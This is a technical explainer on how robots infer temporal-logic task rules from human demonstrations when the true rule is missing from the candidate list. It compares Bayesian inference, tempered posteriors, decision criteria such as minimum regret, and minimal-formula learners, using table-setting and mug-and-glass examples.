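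The inferred formulas contained several needless clauses. One objective was to keep friendly losses to 25% or less, but its formula also required the enemy to lose 75% of its aircraft and the strike aircraft to release their weapons, two events that had often accompanied success. The formula for destroying an assigned target also required shooting down every enemy aircraft, which Shah and colleagues call seemingly unnecessary.

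It's hard to tell how much a missing rule contributed to this. The template can express a limit on friendly losses in one clause, so the extra clauses in that formula probably came from correlations in the data. For "gain and maintain air superiority", no one knows whether any combination of the available propositions matches the expert's judgement.

The formulas agreed closely with the expert on the missions used to infer them, with F1 scores (a standard measure of accuracy) of 0.92 to 0.96 out of 1. On held-out missions, the same prior's scores fell to 0.67 to 0.88. In another test, the program learned only from successful missions and then judged the failed ones. It accepted 37% of the failures for two of the objectives and none for the third. A formula can therefore contain needless clauses and still be too lax, because it may lack the clauses that matter.

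### Learning more slowly from each demonstration

One proposed remedy is to give the data less influence by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. The result is called a tempered posterior. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case where this helps a great deal. They generated points around a flat line. About half had random noise, and the rest lay at a single spot exactly on the line. Their model wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but it included the flat line, which was the closest candidate in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Ordinary Bayesian inference still moved towards more complicated curves as the data grew. The theorems about convergence to the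 closest candidate require conditions that this simple problem did not meet.

With 100 points, a learning rate η of about 0.4 gave good predictions. The best rate depends on the true distribution, which the learner doesn't know, so Grünwald and van Ommen estimate it with a procedure called SafeBayes. For each of several values of η, SafeBayes goes through the data in order, forms the tempered belief from the points so far, and calculates the expected error in predicting the next point with one candidate drawn at random from that belief. It then keeps the η with the lowest total error. It uses a single random candidate because an average of several bad curves can score better than any one of them and hide the problem. For the same reason, choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods gave values close to 1 and didn't help.

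Their experiments concern regression, and they say that whether the effect occurs in real data needs further study. Tempering also has a more basic limit for temporal formulas. It helped the regression learner reach the closest candidate, which was the flat line they wanted, but in the table-setting example the closest candidate is the formula that lets the bowl go first.

If the robot uses η = 0.2 there, its belief after 20 demonstrations is the one ordinary inference reached after four, with probability 0.45 on no constraint and 0.22 on each of the two main alternatives. This is less overconfident, but after 100 demonstrations the probability of no constraint is 0.94 again. With a uniform prior, tempering never changes which candidate is most probable. It would also make the robot need five times as many demonstrations to learn a rule that is on its list.

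### When the robot's own actions supply the data

So far the person has chosen every demonstration. A robot that learns from verdicts on its own runs partly chooses its data, and its choices depend on its belief. Esponda and Pouzo study this kind of loop in economics. Their framework weights the divergence by how often the agent takes each action, so a belief has to fit the consequences of the actions the agent takes, and the actions it never takes don't restrict the belief further.

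In one of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. She assumes that demand follows a straight line, but every line she considers is too flat to pass through both points. While she charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, worth 100, so she raises the price. While she charges 10, every best-fitting line makes the low price look better, so she lowers it. In the only steady state, she charges 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and 10 on the remaining one, and believes that both prices are equally good.

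A robot could get into a similar loop. Suppose it has learned "bowl last" from the 20 demonstrations described above and always sets the table in the order plate, fork, bowl. The person accepts every run, and the robot treats each accepted run as another demonstration. The complete order has three clauses and "bowl last" has two, so each run doubles the odds of the complete order over "bowl last". The complete order starts 45 doublings behind, but after 50 runs the robot assigns a probability of about 0.97 to it being the person's rule, even though the person put the fork down first in half of the original demonstrations.

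Changing the likelihood would stop this drift. Strict formulas get a bonus on the assumption that a run would comply with them only by coincidence if they weren't the person's rule. That assumption fails when the robot chose the run in order to comply. If the robot's own accepted runs give the same likelihood factor to every formula that accepts them, they don't make the complete order more probable relative to "bowl last".

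The robot would still believe that the bowl must go last, because it never puts the bowl down second and so never gets a verdict that could show that this rule is too strict. A robot that wrongly believes the bowl may go first can discover its mistake by trying it, though the person will reject that run.

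## How do the four decision criteria behave when every candidate is wrong?

A robot can hold a wrong belief and still do something the person accepts. After 20 demonstrations, the robot in the plate, fork and bowl example is 94% sure that the order doesn't matter, although the person objects to the bowl going down first. If the robot happens to put the bowl down last, the person won't object. Whether it does depends on its decision criterion, the rule that turns a belief over formulas into a score for each trace.

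### The four scores

For a given trace, let s(φ) be +1 if the trace satisfies the formula φ and −1 if it violates it, and let P(φ) be the probability that the robot assigns to φ. Shah and colleagues define four scores:

- Most likely: s(φ) for the single most probable formula.
- Maximum coverage: Σ s(φ), summed over every formula with a nonzero probability.
- Minimum regret: Σ P(φ) s(φ), summed over the same formulas.
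- Chance constrained: Σ P(φ) s(φ), summed only over the formulas that the planner keeps at risk level δ.

Maximum coverage is recommended when each formula comes from a different expert, and minimum regret when the robot has inferred the formulas from demonstrations. The other two criteria require less computation when a few formulas hold most of the probability.

The "minimum regret" criterion minimises expected regret, although its name could suggest minimax regret. In decision theory, a plan's regret under a candidate is the best score any plan could get under that candidate, minus the score this plan gets. If the robot can satisfy each candidate separately, the regret is 1 − s(φ), and its average over the belief is 1 minus the PUnS score, which the criterion maximises. Minimax regret, which Regan and Boutilier studied for reward functions, minimises the largest regret under any candidate,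 however improbable.

The name "chance constrained" can also mislead, because the risk level δ limits only how much of the robot's own belief the planner ignores. If the person's rule was never among the candidates, δ does not limit how often they reject the result.

### When satisfying the wrong formulas is enough

Let ψ be the person's rule, and let K be a set of candidates that the robot's trace satisfies. K entails ψ on the reachable traces if every trace the robot can produce that satisfies all of K also satisfies ψ. When this holds, the person will accept the robot's trace, because it is reachable and satisfies all of K. If actions can fail and a plan satisfies all of K with probability 0.95, the same entailment guarantees that the person accepts the result with probability at least 0.95.

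A robot can obey the person's rule even if no formula in K matches it. In the example, the person's rule is "the bowl doesn't go first". "Plate before bowl" is stricter, so a robot that follows it never breaks the person's rule. Nine of the 19 candidates each entail the rule.

The condition is useful only if some reachable trace satisfies all of K. The 19 candidates include "plate before fork" and "fork before plate", and no order satisfies both, so together the candidates entail every formula. A robot with such a list has to violate some of its candidates.

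Even when every candidate is wrong, a high enough score can guarantee an acceptable result. Suppose the candidates that each entail the person's actual rule, ψ, have a total probability of w. A trace that breaks ψ must violate all of them, so its score, the probability of acceptance under the robot's belief, is at most 1 − w. Any trace that scores above 1 − w therefore satisfies ψ. The robot can't calculate w because it doesn't know ψ, but a designer who suspects that a particular rule is missing can calculate w for that rule.

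### The same belief under each criterion

Suppose again that the person has demonstrated each of the four acceptable orders equally often, and that the robot chooses at random between orders with equal scores. The four criteria then give these results:

| Criterion | Choice after 4 demonstrations | Choice after 20 | Chance of breaking the rule after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| most likely | any of the six orders | any of the six orders | 1/3 |
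| maximum coverage | any of the six orders | any of the six orders | 1/3 |
| minimum regret | bowl last | bowl last | 0 |
| chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | bowl last | any of the six orders | 1/3 |

The most probable formula is "no ordering constraint", which all six orders satisfy. A robot that plans with this formula alone has no reason to avoid the two orders that start with the bowl.

Maximum coverage also produces a tie. Each order satisfies seven of the 19 candidates, namely the empty one, three single pairs, one "first" rule, one "last" rule and one complete order, so every order scores 7 − 12 = −5. The demonstrations don't affect this score because the criterion doesn't use the probabilities.

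In practice, sampling could break this tie. After four demonstrations, the three candidates that fit worst ("bowl first" and the two complete orders that start with the bowl) have probabilities of about 0.000007 each, so 10,000 samples would probably miss all three. Each bowl-first order would then satisfy five candidates and every other order seven, so the robot would choose among the four acceptable orders. Its success would depend on how many samples the designer happened to choose.

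Under minimum regret, what matters is the probability that the belief assigns to each order being acceptable:

| Order | After 4 demonstrations | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| bowl last | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| bowl second | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| bowl first | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The robot chooses to put the bowl last because doing so also satisfies "plate before bowl" and "fork before bowl". These candidates become less probable as demonstrations accumulate, but their probability never reaches zero, so they still break ties between orders that are equally good under "no ordering constraint".

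The margin becomes small enough for other considerations to outweigh it. In their simulated examples, Shah and colleagues multiply the reward by 0.95 for every step the robot takes. Suppose the bowl is at the front of the cupboard, and taking out anything else first adds three steps. After 20 demonstrations, a bowl-first run has a reward of 2 × 0.94 − 1 = 0.88. The extra steps reduce the bowl-last reward from 1.00 to 0.86, so the robot puts the bowl down first. After four demonstrations, the robot would have taken the extra steps, because the bowl-first reward was still negative.

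The chance-constrained planner with δ = 0.1 needs four formulas after four demonstrations, because the top three have a total probability of just under 0.9. Only an order with the bowl last satisfies all four, whichever of the tied candidates the planner adds as the fourth. After 20 demonstrations, "no ordering constraint" exceeds 0.9 by itself, so the planner drops the other formulas and breaks the rule a third of the time, despite the nominal 10% risk. Setting δ = 0.05 still works then, because the planner must also keep either "plate before bowl" or "fork before bowl". That setting fails after 24 demonstrations, when "no ordering constraint" reaches 0.97.

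Minimax regret would not have helped. Every order violates some candidate, so the largest regret is the same for all six. If the robot may choose at random, it minimizes its largest regret by using each order a sixth of the time, because each complete-order candidate accepts only one order. It would then break the person's rule in a third of its runs.

With the same list, the robot does better when the person usually leaves the bowl until last. It settles on "bowl last", which entails the person's rule, so it makes no mistakes under any of the criteria that use the probabilities, including the "most likely" criterion. A belief that is stricter than necessary can therefore be safer for planning than one that is too lax.

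### Where minimum regret fails

No criterion can help if the person's rule depends on a fact that no proposition represents. Under all four criteria, holding the glass by the rim then scores the same as holding it by the base, and both can even score a perfect 1.0. The software that plans the arm's movements will choose the grip based on something else, such as a shorter path, and will satisfy the person's rule only by chance.

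Minimum regret can also choose the one option that the person always rejects. Suppose a person wants a mug or a glass on the table, but not both, because the table is small. They demonstrate the task once with a mug and once with a glass. The robot has four candidates: no requirement, F Mug, F Glass, and both together. With equal priors and the same weights as before, the belief gives these probabilities of acceptance:

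| What the robot puts out | Candidates satisfied | Probability of acceptance | Person accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug and glass | all four | 1.00 | no |
| mug only | two | 0.90 | yes |
| glass only | two | 0.90 | yes |
| neither | one | 0.80 | no |

A robot using minimum regret, maximum coverage or the chance-constrained criterion with δ = 0.1 puts out both. A robot that plans with the most likely formula, "no requirement", chooses among all four options and is right half the time. The candidates are consistent with one another, but together they entail the opposite of the person's rule. Satisfying every candidate is a good hedge against rules that demand too little, but it does harm when the missing rule sets a limit.

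Shah and colleagues observed the behaviour behind this failure in a small simulation. An agent started in the middle of a square and could move to any corner. All three candidate formulas required it to avoid one corner, T₀, and each required it to visit a different one of the others, W₀ (probability 0.4), W₁ (0.25) or W₂ (0.35). Under minimum regret and maximum coverage, the trained agent visited W₀, W₁ and W₂ in every run. They did not test a case where the person's rule was missing from the candidates, but a person who wanted exactly one of the three corners visited would have rejected all of these runs.

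In another of their simulations, maximum coverage and minimum regret lead to different behavior. One candidate, with a probability of 0.8, required a visit to W₂, while two others, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, prohibited it and required W₀ or W₁ instead. Maximum coverage satisfied the two improbable formulas, and minimum regret satisfied the probable one. If the person's unlisted rule were "W₀, then W₁, and never W₂", the maximum-coverage agent would sometimes comply by chance, but the minimum-regret agent never would. Minimum regret does better in the bowl example because of how the missing rule relates to the candidates, but the robot doesn't know that relation.

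### What the table-setting experiment measured

Shah and colleagues compared three of the criteria on the dinner table, using the belief with 25 formulas. Because three of the eight pieces form a stack, only 6,720 of the 40,320 possible orders are valid. In simulation, each attempt to place something succeeded 80% of the time. They ran each trained policy 20 times on the robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation:

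| Criterion | Formulas kept | Violations in 20 runs on the arm | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders used in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The belief included the true formula, so the experiment does not test what happens when the formula space excludes it. But two of the policies came from planners that had probably dropped that formula.

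The most likely policy is the clearer case. Shah and colleagues report that its formula lacked a required ordering constraint. The counts fit a formula that leaves one pair in the stack free, for instance one that puts the large plate first but allows the small plate and the bowl in either order. Such a formula allows 13,440 orders, half of them valid. A robot choosing evenly among them would break the true rule in 50% of its runs and use about 10,400 different orders in 20,000 runs. The measured figures were 50.4% and 10,215 orders. A planner with a single formula that is too lax therefore treats everything the formula allows as equally good, much as the bowl example predicts.

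With δ = 0.3, the planner kept three formulas. The paper doesn't list them, but the true formula's rank suggests that it wasn't among them. The policy still succeeded in 19,987 of 20,000 simulated runs, probably because the three formulas together required the correct stacking order.

Its 13 violations are more than the 5 at δ = 0.1, where the true formula was presumably included, but the difference is weak evidence because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten if both policies had the same underlying failure rate. Minimum regret, which took the true formula into account, also led to three violations, so some of these errors probably come from imperfect learning or randomness in how the policy picks actions.

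The last column of the table shows that caution makes the robot's behaviour less varied. The minimum-regret robot used 1,962 of the 6,720 valid orders, but it would have used about 6,400 if it had chosen evenly among them. Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between creativity and risk. When the person's rule is not among the robot's candidates, the narrower range of behaviour can help or harm, as in the bowl and mug examples.

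A direct test would remove the true formula from the 25 candidates, retrain a policy under each criterion, and count how often each policy violates the removed formula. The test would have to be repeated with different kinds of true formula, because the predictions for minimum regret when the missing formula sets an order are the opposite of those when it sets a limit.

### Decision rules that allow for a wrong list

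None of the four criteria has a term for the possibility that the whole list is wrong. Economists and statisticians have proposed decision rules that do. (In work on temporal logic, "robust planning" usually means something else. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, for example, guard against unpredictable results of a robot's movements, but take the formula as given.)

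Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider a decision maker, such as a government choosing a climate policy, who has a set Q of models and fears that none is correct. The score of a plan f is

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ · min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

The utility of the outcome is u, p ranges over all probability distributions, and R is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (with natural logarithms). For each plan, the decision maker imagines the worst distribution p, with a penalty on p for moving away from the models in Q. A smaller λ lowers the penalty and so represents a more fearful decision maker.

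If the robot treats its whole belief as one model, the score has a simple form. For a plan that the person accepts with probability a, with utility 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, it is

V = −λ ln(1 − a + a·e^(−1/λ)).

This always increases with a, so the fear of misspecification doesn't change the ranking of pass-or-fail plans. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call preferences with this property bet-consistent and say they reflect a mild form of this fear.

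The cautious rule widens the gap between the two plans. With λ = 0.25 and the belief after 20 demonstrations, putting the bowl last keeps its value of 1.00, while the value of putting it first falls from 0.94 to 0.64. The three extra steps at the cupboard reduce the value of putting the bowl last to 0.86, but it is now the better choice. The robot therefore avoids the mistake it made under minimum regret, when it put the bowl first to save time.

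It makes the mug and glass problem worse. The robot's belief gives probability 1 to the person accepting both, so the value of putting out both stays at 1.00, while the value of "mug only" falls from 0.90 to 0.53. The person always rejects a table with both, yet the robot now prefers that option by a wider margin. This happens because the divergence is infinite for any p that gives positive probability to something q rules out. The belief rules out the person rejecting both, so the robot never considers that possibility, however small λ is. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the infinite penalty from an axiom that two plans must be equally good if they are almost surely identical under every model in Q. Without that axiom, finite penalties are possible, but the designer has to choose them.

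Treating each formula as a separate model in Q doesn't solve the problem. As λ grows, the score approaches the worst result under any listed model. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues classify this worst-case criterion as neutral towards misspecification. It allows for uncertainty about which listed model is right but assumes that one of them is. In the bowl example it produces another tie, because each order violates at least one candidate formula.

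Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, ask how far the belief would have to change before a different action became better. They consider every distribution within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the belief, and prove that the worst one for an action is obtained by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by exp(λL) and rescaling, where L is the loss from taking that action if the hypothesis is true and λ grows with the allowed divergence. A formula with zero probability stays at zero, as under Bayes' rule.

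The same method can compare two actions through the difference between their losses. After four demonstrations, "bowl last" stays ahead of the order bowl, plate, fork unless the robot multiplies the weight of every formula that favours that order by about 24 and divides the weight of every formula that favours "bowl last" by the same amount. If the right formula is on the list, this is a useful sign that the choice is stable. But the comparison also makes "mug and glass" look completely stable, since no neighbourhood of any size would reverse that choice when no listed formula accepts the mug alone and rejects the mug and glass together.

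Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, doubt that Kullback-Leibler neighbourhoods are the right way to describe robustness and that the approach extends easily beyond choices between two actions. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) objects that such analyses often start from a model with strong assumptions and relax them only modestly.

An older method, which Watson and Holmes review, replaces the belief with (1 − ε) times the belief plus ε times another distribution. If the other distribution can be anything, including one in which the person rejects the plan, the worst-case probability of acceptance falls from a to (1 − ε)a. With ε = 0.1, "mug and glass" falls to 0.90 and "mug only" to 0.81. The robot is no longer certain, but it ranks the plans the same way, because a general doubt about the list reduces every plan's probability by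 the same factor. This doubt can change the choice only if there is an option whose value doesn't depend on the person's rule, such as asking them.

Recent work treats fear of misspecification more flexibly. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), the agent's concern fades when a model explains past observations well, which can make its behaviour cycle. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) has separate settings for the agent's attitude to not knowing which model is right and for its fear that the models are misspecified. The first idea is difficult to apply to a robot because someone must decide what counts as explaining the data well. If the test is only whether the demonstrations satisfy the formula, "no ordering constraint" always passes, and the concern would fade while the robot still had the wrong rule.

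### Repeating what the person did

The robot could also consider every set of orders that the person might accept, instead of a list of formulas. With six orders, there are 2⁶ = 64 such sets. If the person accepts all four orders they demonstrated, only four sets remain, differing in which of the two bowl-first orders they include. Only the demonstrated orders belong to all four sets, so a robot that must act acceptably whatever the person's rule is should repeat one of them.

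This argument doesn't use a grammar or a prior, and it works where minimum regret fails. A robot that repeats a demonstration puts out either a mug or a glass, never both. But the argument relies on several conditions.

Copying a demonstration works only if the person considers that demonstration acceptable. If one recording in ten contains a slip, copying a random recording fails about one time in ten. An order the person has shown nine times is safer, because it is unacceptable only if all nine recordings were slips.

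The robot also has to copy everything the rule depends on. Repeating the trace is not enough if the person cares how the robot holds the glass. Repeating the whole movement would preserve the grip if the recording captured the person's hands and the robot's gripper can hold the glass the same way.

Failed actions can change the timing. If each placement succeeds 80% of the time, the robot places all eight pieces without a retry in only 17% of runs. A retry doesn't affect a rule about order, or any other rule that LTL can express without "next", because repeating a step doesn't change whether such a formula holds. A retry does matter if the bowl must follow the plate at the very next step.

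Finally, the occasion has to be the same in every way that matters to the person. A demonstration for two guests doesn't show the robot how to lay the table for three, and the robot can't repeat a demonstrated order if the fork is missing. A person who wants the table laid the same way every evening may reject Monday's arrangement on Tuesday if the robot used a different one in between.

Where these conditions hold, the robot can keep its criterion and at least break ties in score by picking a plan it has seen the person use. In the bowl example, this removes every violation under the most likely, maximum coverage and chance-constrained criteria. It isn't enough for the mug and glass, where the wrong option scores strictly higher, so the robot would have to prefer demonstrated traces even when they score lower. That would defeat much of the purpose of inferring a rule, which was to handle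 situations that nobody had demonstrated.

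## How much depends on the grammar and on the limit on formula size?

If the person's rule is missing from the robot's list of candidate formulas, a designer can add operators to the grammar or raise the limit on formula size until the list probably contains it. But a longer list takes longer to search and is more likely to include a wrong formula that fits everything the robot has seen.

### Without a limit, some formula always fits

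Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, study how to learn an LTL formula from traces that someone has sorted into accepted and rejected ones. They point out that the task is easy if a formula can be any length. For each accepted trace α and each rejected trace β, find the first step at which they differ, and write a formula φ(α,β) that is true of α and false of β at that step, using "next" to count the steps. Then combine these formulas:

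⋁ over α of ( ⋀ over β of φ(α,β) ).

Every accepted trace satisfies all the comparisons in its own bracket, so it satisfies the whole formula. Every rejected trace fails at least one comparison in every bracket, so it violates the formula.

Suppose a person doesn't want the robot to touch the rim of the glass, but the robot's only propositions are Mug and Glass. It has three verdicts:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Verdict |
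|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | glass | glass, mug | accepted |
| B | mug | mug | mug, glass | accepted |
| C | nothing | mug | mug, glass | rejected (touched the rim) |

A and C first differ at step 2, where only A has the glass in place, so X Glass separates them. B and C differ at step 1, where Mug separates them. The combined formula, X Glass ∨ Mug, fits all three verdicts but does not mention the rim. If a later run contradicts it, the same construction produces a longer formula that fits.

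The construction fails only if an accepted run and a rejected run have the same trace. This would happen if the robot repeated run A while holding the glass by its rim. It is worth checking for such a pair before any search.

### What a limit can reveal

Neider and Gavran search for the smallest formula that fits the traces, where size is the number of distinct subformulas. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, their program translates the question of whether any formula of size n fits into a problem in propositional logic, which a standard solver can solve. The search must end because the long formula above always fits.

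No formula of size 1 or 2 fits the three runs in the table, but X Mug → Mug, which has size 3, does. It means that if the mug is in place at step 2, it was already in place at step 1. A search with a size limit of 3 returns this formula, though it is nonsense as a rule. With a limit of 2, the search would have failed, showing that no rule that short explains the verdicts.

Counting the formulas within a size limit shows how many verdicts are needed. A formula can be built in numbered slots. Slot i holds one of p propositions, one of four one-place operators applied to an earlier slot, or one of four two-place operators applied to two earlier slots, so it has p + 4(i − 1) + 4(i − 1)² options. With eight propositions, multiplying the options for each slot gives at most about 20 million formulas of size 5 or less, and at most about 10¹⁹ of size 10 or less.

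Suppose the verdicts were fair coin tosses, unrelated to the traces. A given formula would fit all m verdicts with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the chance that at least one formula within the limit fits is at most the number of formulas times 2⁻ᵐ. This bound falls below one in a thousand with 35 verdicts for a limit of 5, and with 74 for a limit of 10. With fewer verdicts, the bound gives less assurance that a fit is not due to chance.

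When a person's rule is missing from the candidate formulas, their verdicts are still usually easier for a candidate to fit than random verdicts would be. Suppose the person objects only to the bowl being placed first. The formula "plate before bowl" fits all their verdicts until they accept the order fork, bowl, plate. The search fails only when every short candidate gets at least one trace wrong.

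When the search finds no short formula, the robot can't tell why from the failure alone. Neider and Gavran require the formula to fit every example, so the search can fail because one example is mislabeled or because the person's rule is not among the formulas considered. If the robot has only accepted runs, a formula that is always true fits them all, so the search never fails.

Their faster method loses this signal. It runs the exact search on small subsets of the traces and joins the results with "and", "or" and "not" until the combined formula fits all the traces. They tested both methods on 192 samples, each generated from a common LTL pattern. The exact search often timed out once the traces totaled more than about 2,000 steps (for example, 200 traces of ten steps each). With its best settings, the faster method never timed out, but its formulas were 1.41 times as large on average and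 up to four times as large. A short true formula existed for every sample, so the experiment doesn't show how either method behaves without one.

### Shortest formula first, from demonstrations alone

A robot that sees only good examples needs some other reason to reject formulas that are too lax. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume that people don't waste effort. Their method works like this:

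1. Propose a formula of the current size that every demonstration satisfies.
2. Look for a trajectory that also satisfies it but costs clearly less than a demonstration, for example because it is shorter.
3. If there is one, reject the formula, since the person would have taken the cheaper route if the formula were their whole rule.
4. If no formula of this size survives, increase the size by one.

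In one simulation, a robot arm had to press a button on a tap, pick up the cup, and deliver it, keeping it upright after grasping it. The method found the true formula from two demonstrations, at a formula size of 11. The first two candidates let the arm pick up the cup before pressing the button, and the method ruled both out by finding more efficient trajectories. Each round took about 30 minutes.

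Chou and colleagues prove that the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations. The proof assumes, among other things, that the true formula is in the space being searched. If it isn't, the method may return another formula that still makes every demonstration look efficient.

Even when the space contains the true formula, the method can learn one that is too lax. In another simulation, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. From one demonstration, the method learned a formula that didn't require visiting the coffee machine before the goal, because the most efficient route went to the coffee machine first anyway. The wrong formula and the true one both had size 14, so a size limit couldn't separate them. A second demonstration separated them, using a floor plan where the person had to double back for the coffee.

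This method and Bayesian specification inference therefore tend to make opposite mistakes. In the drink task, both demonstrations passed through a region where the arm could have handed over the cup. This method correctly ignored that pattern, partly because passing through the region took no extra effort. But it could miss a real rule that takes no extra effort to follow. The Bayesian method favors formulas with more clauses, so it tends to treat incidental patterns like this one as rules.

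Chou and colleagues also give a conservativeness guarantee, but it covers uncertainty about where each proposition holds, such as which positions count as "at the tap", rather than a formula missing from those the robot considers. Their method can learn these regions from demonstrations and identify positions that belong to a region under every estimate consistent with them. If the formula's structure and the person's costs are known, those positions are certain to lie in the true region, provided it is among the candidate regions. In the experiments, the candidates were boxes, so the guarantee would not cover a round region.

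### Size depends on the vocabulary

The formula for the drink task has size 11 only because Chou and colleagues added two operators to the grammar, one for "a before b" and one for "a holds from the moment b does". The same formula has size 15 when written with the usual operators, so a limit of 12 would exclude that version.

A limit on the number of automaton states, another common way to bound a rule, excludes different rules than a limit on formula size does. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) use machines that read the propositions at each step and output a reward. Such a machine needs only three states for "check the pan at every second step", though no LTL formula expresses this rule. By contrast, "visit each of eight places at some point" has an LTL formula of size 23, but the machine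 needs 256 states to remember which places the robot has visited.

Without a limit on states, a machine can also list the data. Xu and colleagues prove that if episodes have a maximum length and there are finitely many reward values, some machine reproduces any given reward function exactly. Their proof builds the states from the steps of every possible trajectory. For eight pieces of tableware placed one at a time, a machine that records the full order of arrival needs 109,601 states, whereas one for the rule "the bowl doesn't go first" needs three.

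Their learner adds a state when two histories it had treated as equivalent lead to different results after the same continuation, so the number of states isn't fixed in advance. A designer could watch this number, since a machine that keeps growing may be listing cases instead of finding a rule. But the learner needs the result of every sequence it queries. In a simulation it can run as many episodes as it needs, but a person would have to judge each one.

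### What the comparison of priors measured

The three priors over orderings that Shah and colleagues used form a nested family. Every complete order is also a set of chains, and every set of chains is also a set of trees. The last row below adds the remaining partial orders, including rules such as "the napkin goes after both the fork and the knife":

| Orderings allowed | 3 subtasks | 4 subtasks | 5 subtasks | 8 subtasks |
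|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete orders | 6 | 24 | 120 | 40,320 |
| separate chains | 13 | 73 | 501 | 394,353 |
| trees | 16 | 125 | 1,296 | 4,782,969 |
| all partial orders | 19 | 219 | 4,231 | 431,723,379 |

In the simulation with four places in a fixed order, all of these spaces contain the true rule. With few demonstrations, the tree prior recovered more of the correct orderings than the chain prior. With more demonstrations, the chain prior recovered the rule exactly, but the tree prior had not done so even after 30 demonstrations. In a simulation with five places and no required order, both priors ranked the true formula first with ten or more demonstrations, though the tree prior's belief included more unnecessary orderings.

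These results compare formula spaces that contain the true rule. Shah and colleagues left the complete-order prior out of both five-place simulations, where it excludes the true rule.

In the simulation with no required order, suppose the agent can reach all five places and chooses one of the 120 orders at random each time. Twenty demonstrations would then include at least one repeated order about 81% of the time. Under the weights from the plate, fork and bowl example, an order that appears twice gets odds of about 16,000 to 1 over an order that appears once. The robot would therefore usually become almost certain of one complete order, or divide its belief among a few, even though the person had no order in mind.

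Shah and colleagues also ran TempLogIn, a program by Kong and colleagues that searches for formulas clause by clause. With a limit of three clauses, it finished in 33 minutes, but its formulas captured none of the required behaviour in any simulation. With five or ten clauses, it hadn't finished after 24 hours. In the three-part template, visiting four places in a fixed order takes ten clauses (four for the visits and six for the order), so a limit of three was probably far too low.

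The Bayesian method took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. These times can't be compared fairly with TempLogIn's, because TempLogIn also inferred the propositions from raw signals, while the Bayesian method was given them. The Bayesian method draws a fixed number of samples, so it finishes even when the space of formulas is far too large to search completely.

### The likelihood can matter as much as the list

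The clause bonus depends on how a formula is written. For a complete order of three objects, each compliant demonstration multiplies the formula's weight by 8 if the formula includes the implied pair and by 4 if it doesn't, although the rule is the same.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by comparing the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random. Let c be the probability that random actions satisfy a rule, and s the probability that the demonstrator does. Each demonstration that complies multiplies the rule's weight by s/c, and each violation multiplies it by (1 − s)/(1 − c). Suppose a rule specifies the complete order of three objects, which random actions produce one time in six. If the demonstrator always succeeds, each demonstration that complies multiplies the rule's weight by 6, however the rule is written.

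This change can reverse the robot's belief. The bowl example has 19 candidates and 20 demonstrations, in which the person uses each of the four acceptable orders five times. If s is set for each candidate to the share of demonstrations that comply with it, and candidates satisfied less often than chance are dropped, "plate before bowl" gets a weight of 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 14, against 1 for "no ordering constraint". The robot then gives a bowl-first order a probability of only 0.04 of being acceptable, compared with 0.94 under clause counting.

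The list still doesn't contain the person's rule. The robot now explains the misfit by assuming that the person breaks their own rule a quarter of the time. If it assumes that they succeed 99% of the time at any rule that constrains the order, it again favors "no ordering constraint". A designer who tests only different grammars could miss how much the result depends on the assumed success rate.

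### Planning under several grammars

A practical test is to repeat the inference under several nested grammars and size limits, plan with each resulting belief, and compare what the robot would do. The data, propositions and decision criterion stay the same throughout. Each plan should also be scored under the other beliefs, because two different plans may be equally acceptable under all of them.

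The similarity between two formulas can be a misleading guide to how well a robot will follow the true rule. Shah and colleagues measure similarity by dividing the number of clauses the formulas share by the number that appear in either. The true formula for the dinner table has 12 clauses. Adding the needless "fork before spoon" gives a similarity of 12/13, and leaving out "small plate before bowl" gives 11/12, both of which round to 0.92. The extra clause is usually harmless, but a robot that plans with the shorter formula alone breaks the true rule about half the time.

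The bowl example shows what comparing plans can reveal. The table uses clause counting and equal priors again, and adds a fifth grammar that allows "or" in ordering clauses and so includes the person's rule. The last column uses minimum regret and the cupboard from the earlier example, where taking out anything before the bowl adds three steps:

| Grammar | Candidates | Probability that bowl first is acceptable, after 4 demonstrations | After 20 | Plan after 20 |
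|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete orders | 6 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | one of the four demonstrated orders |
| separate chains | 13 | 0.50 | 0.94 | bowl first |
| trees | 16 | 0.47 | 0.94 | bowl first |
| all partial orders | 19 | 0.46 | 0.94 | bowl first |
| partial orders with "or" | 22 | 0.06 | below 0.001 | bowl last |

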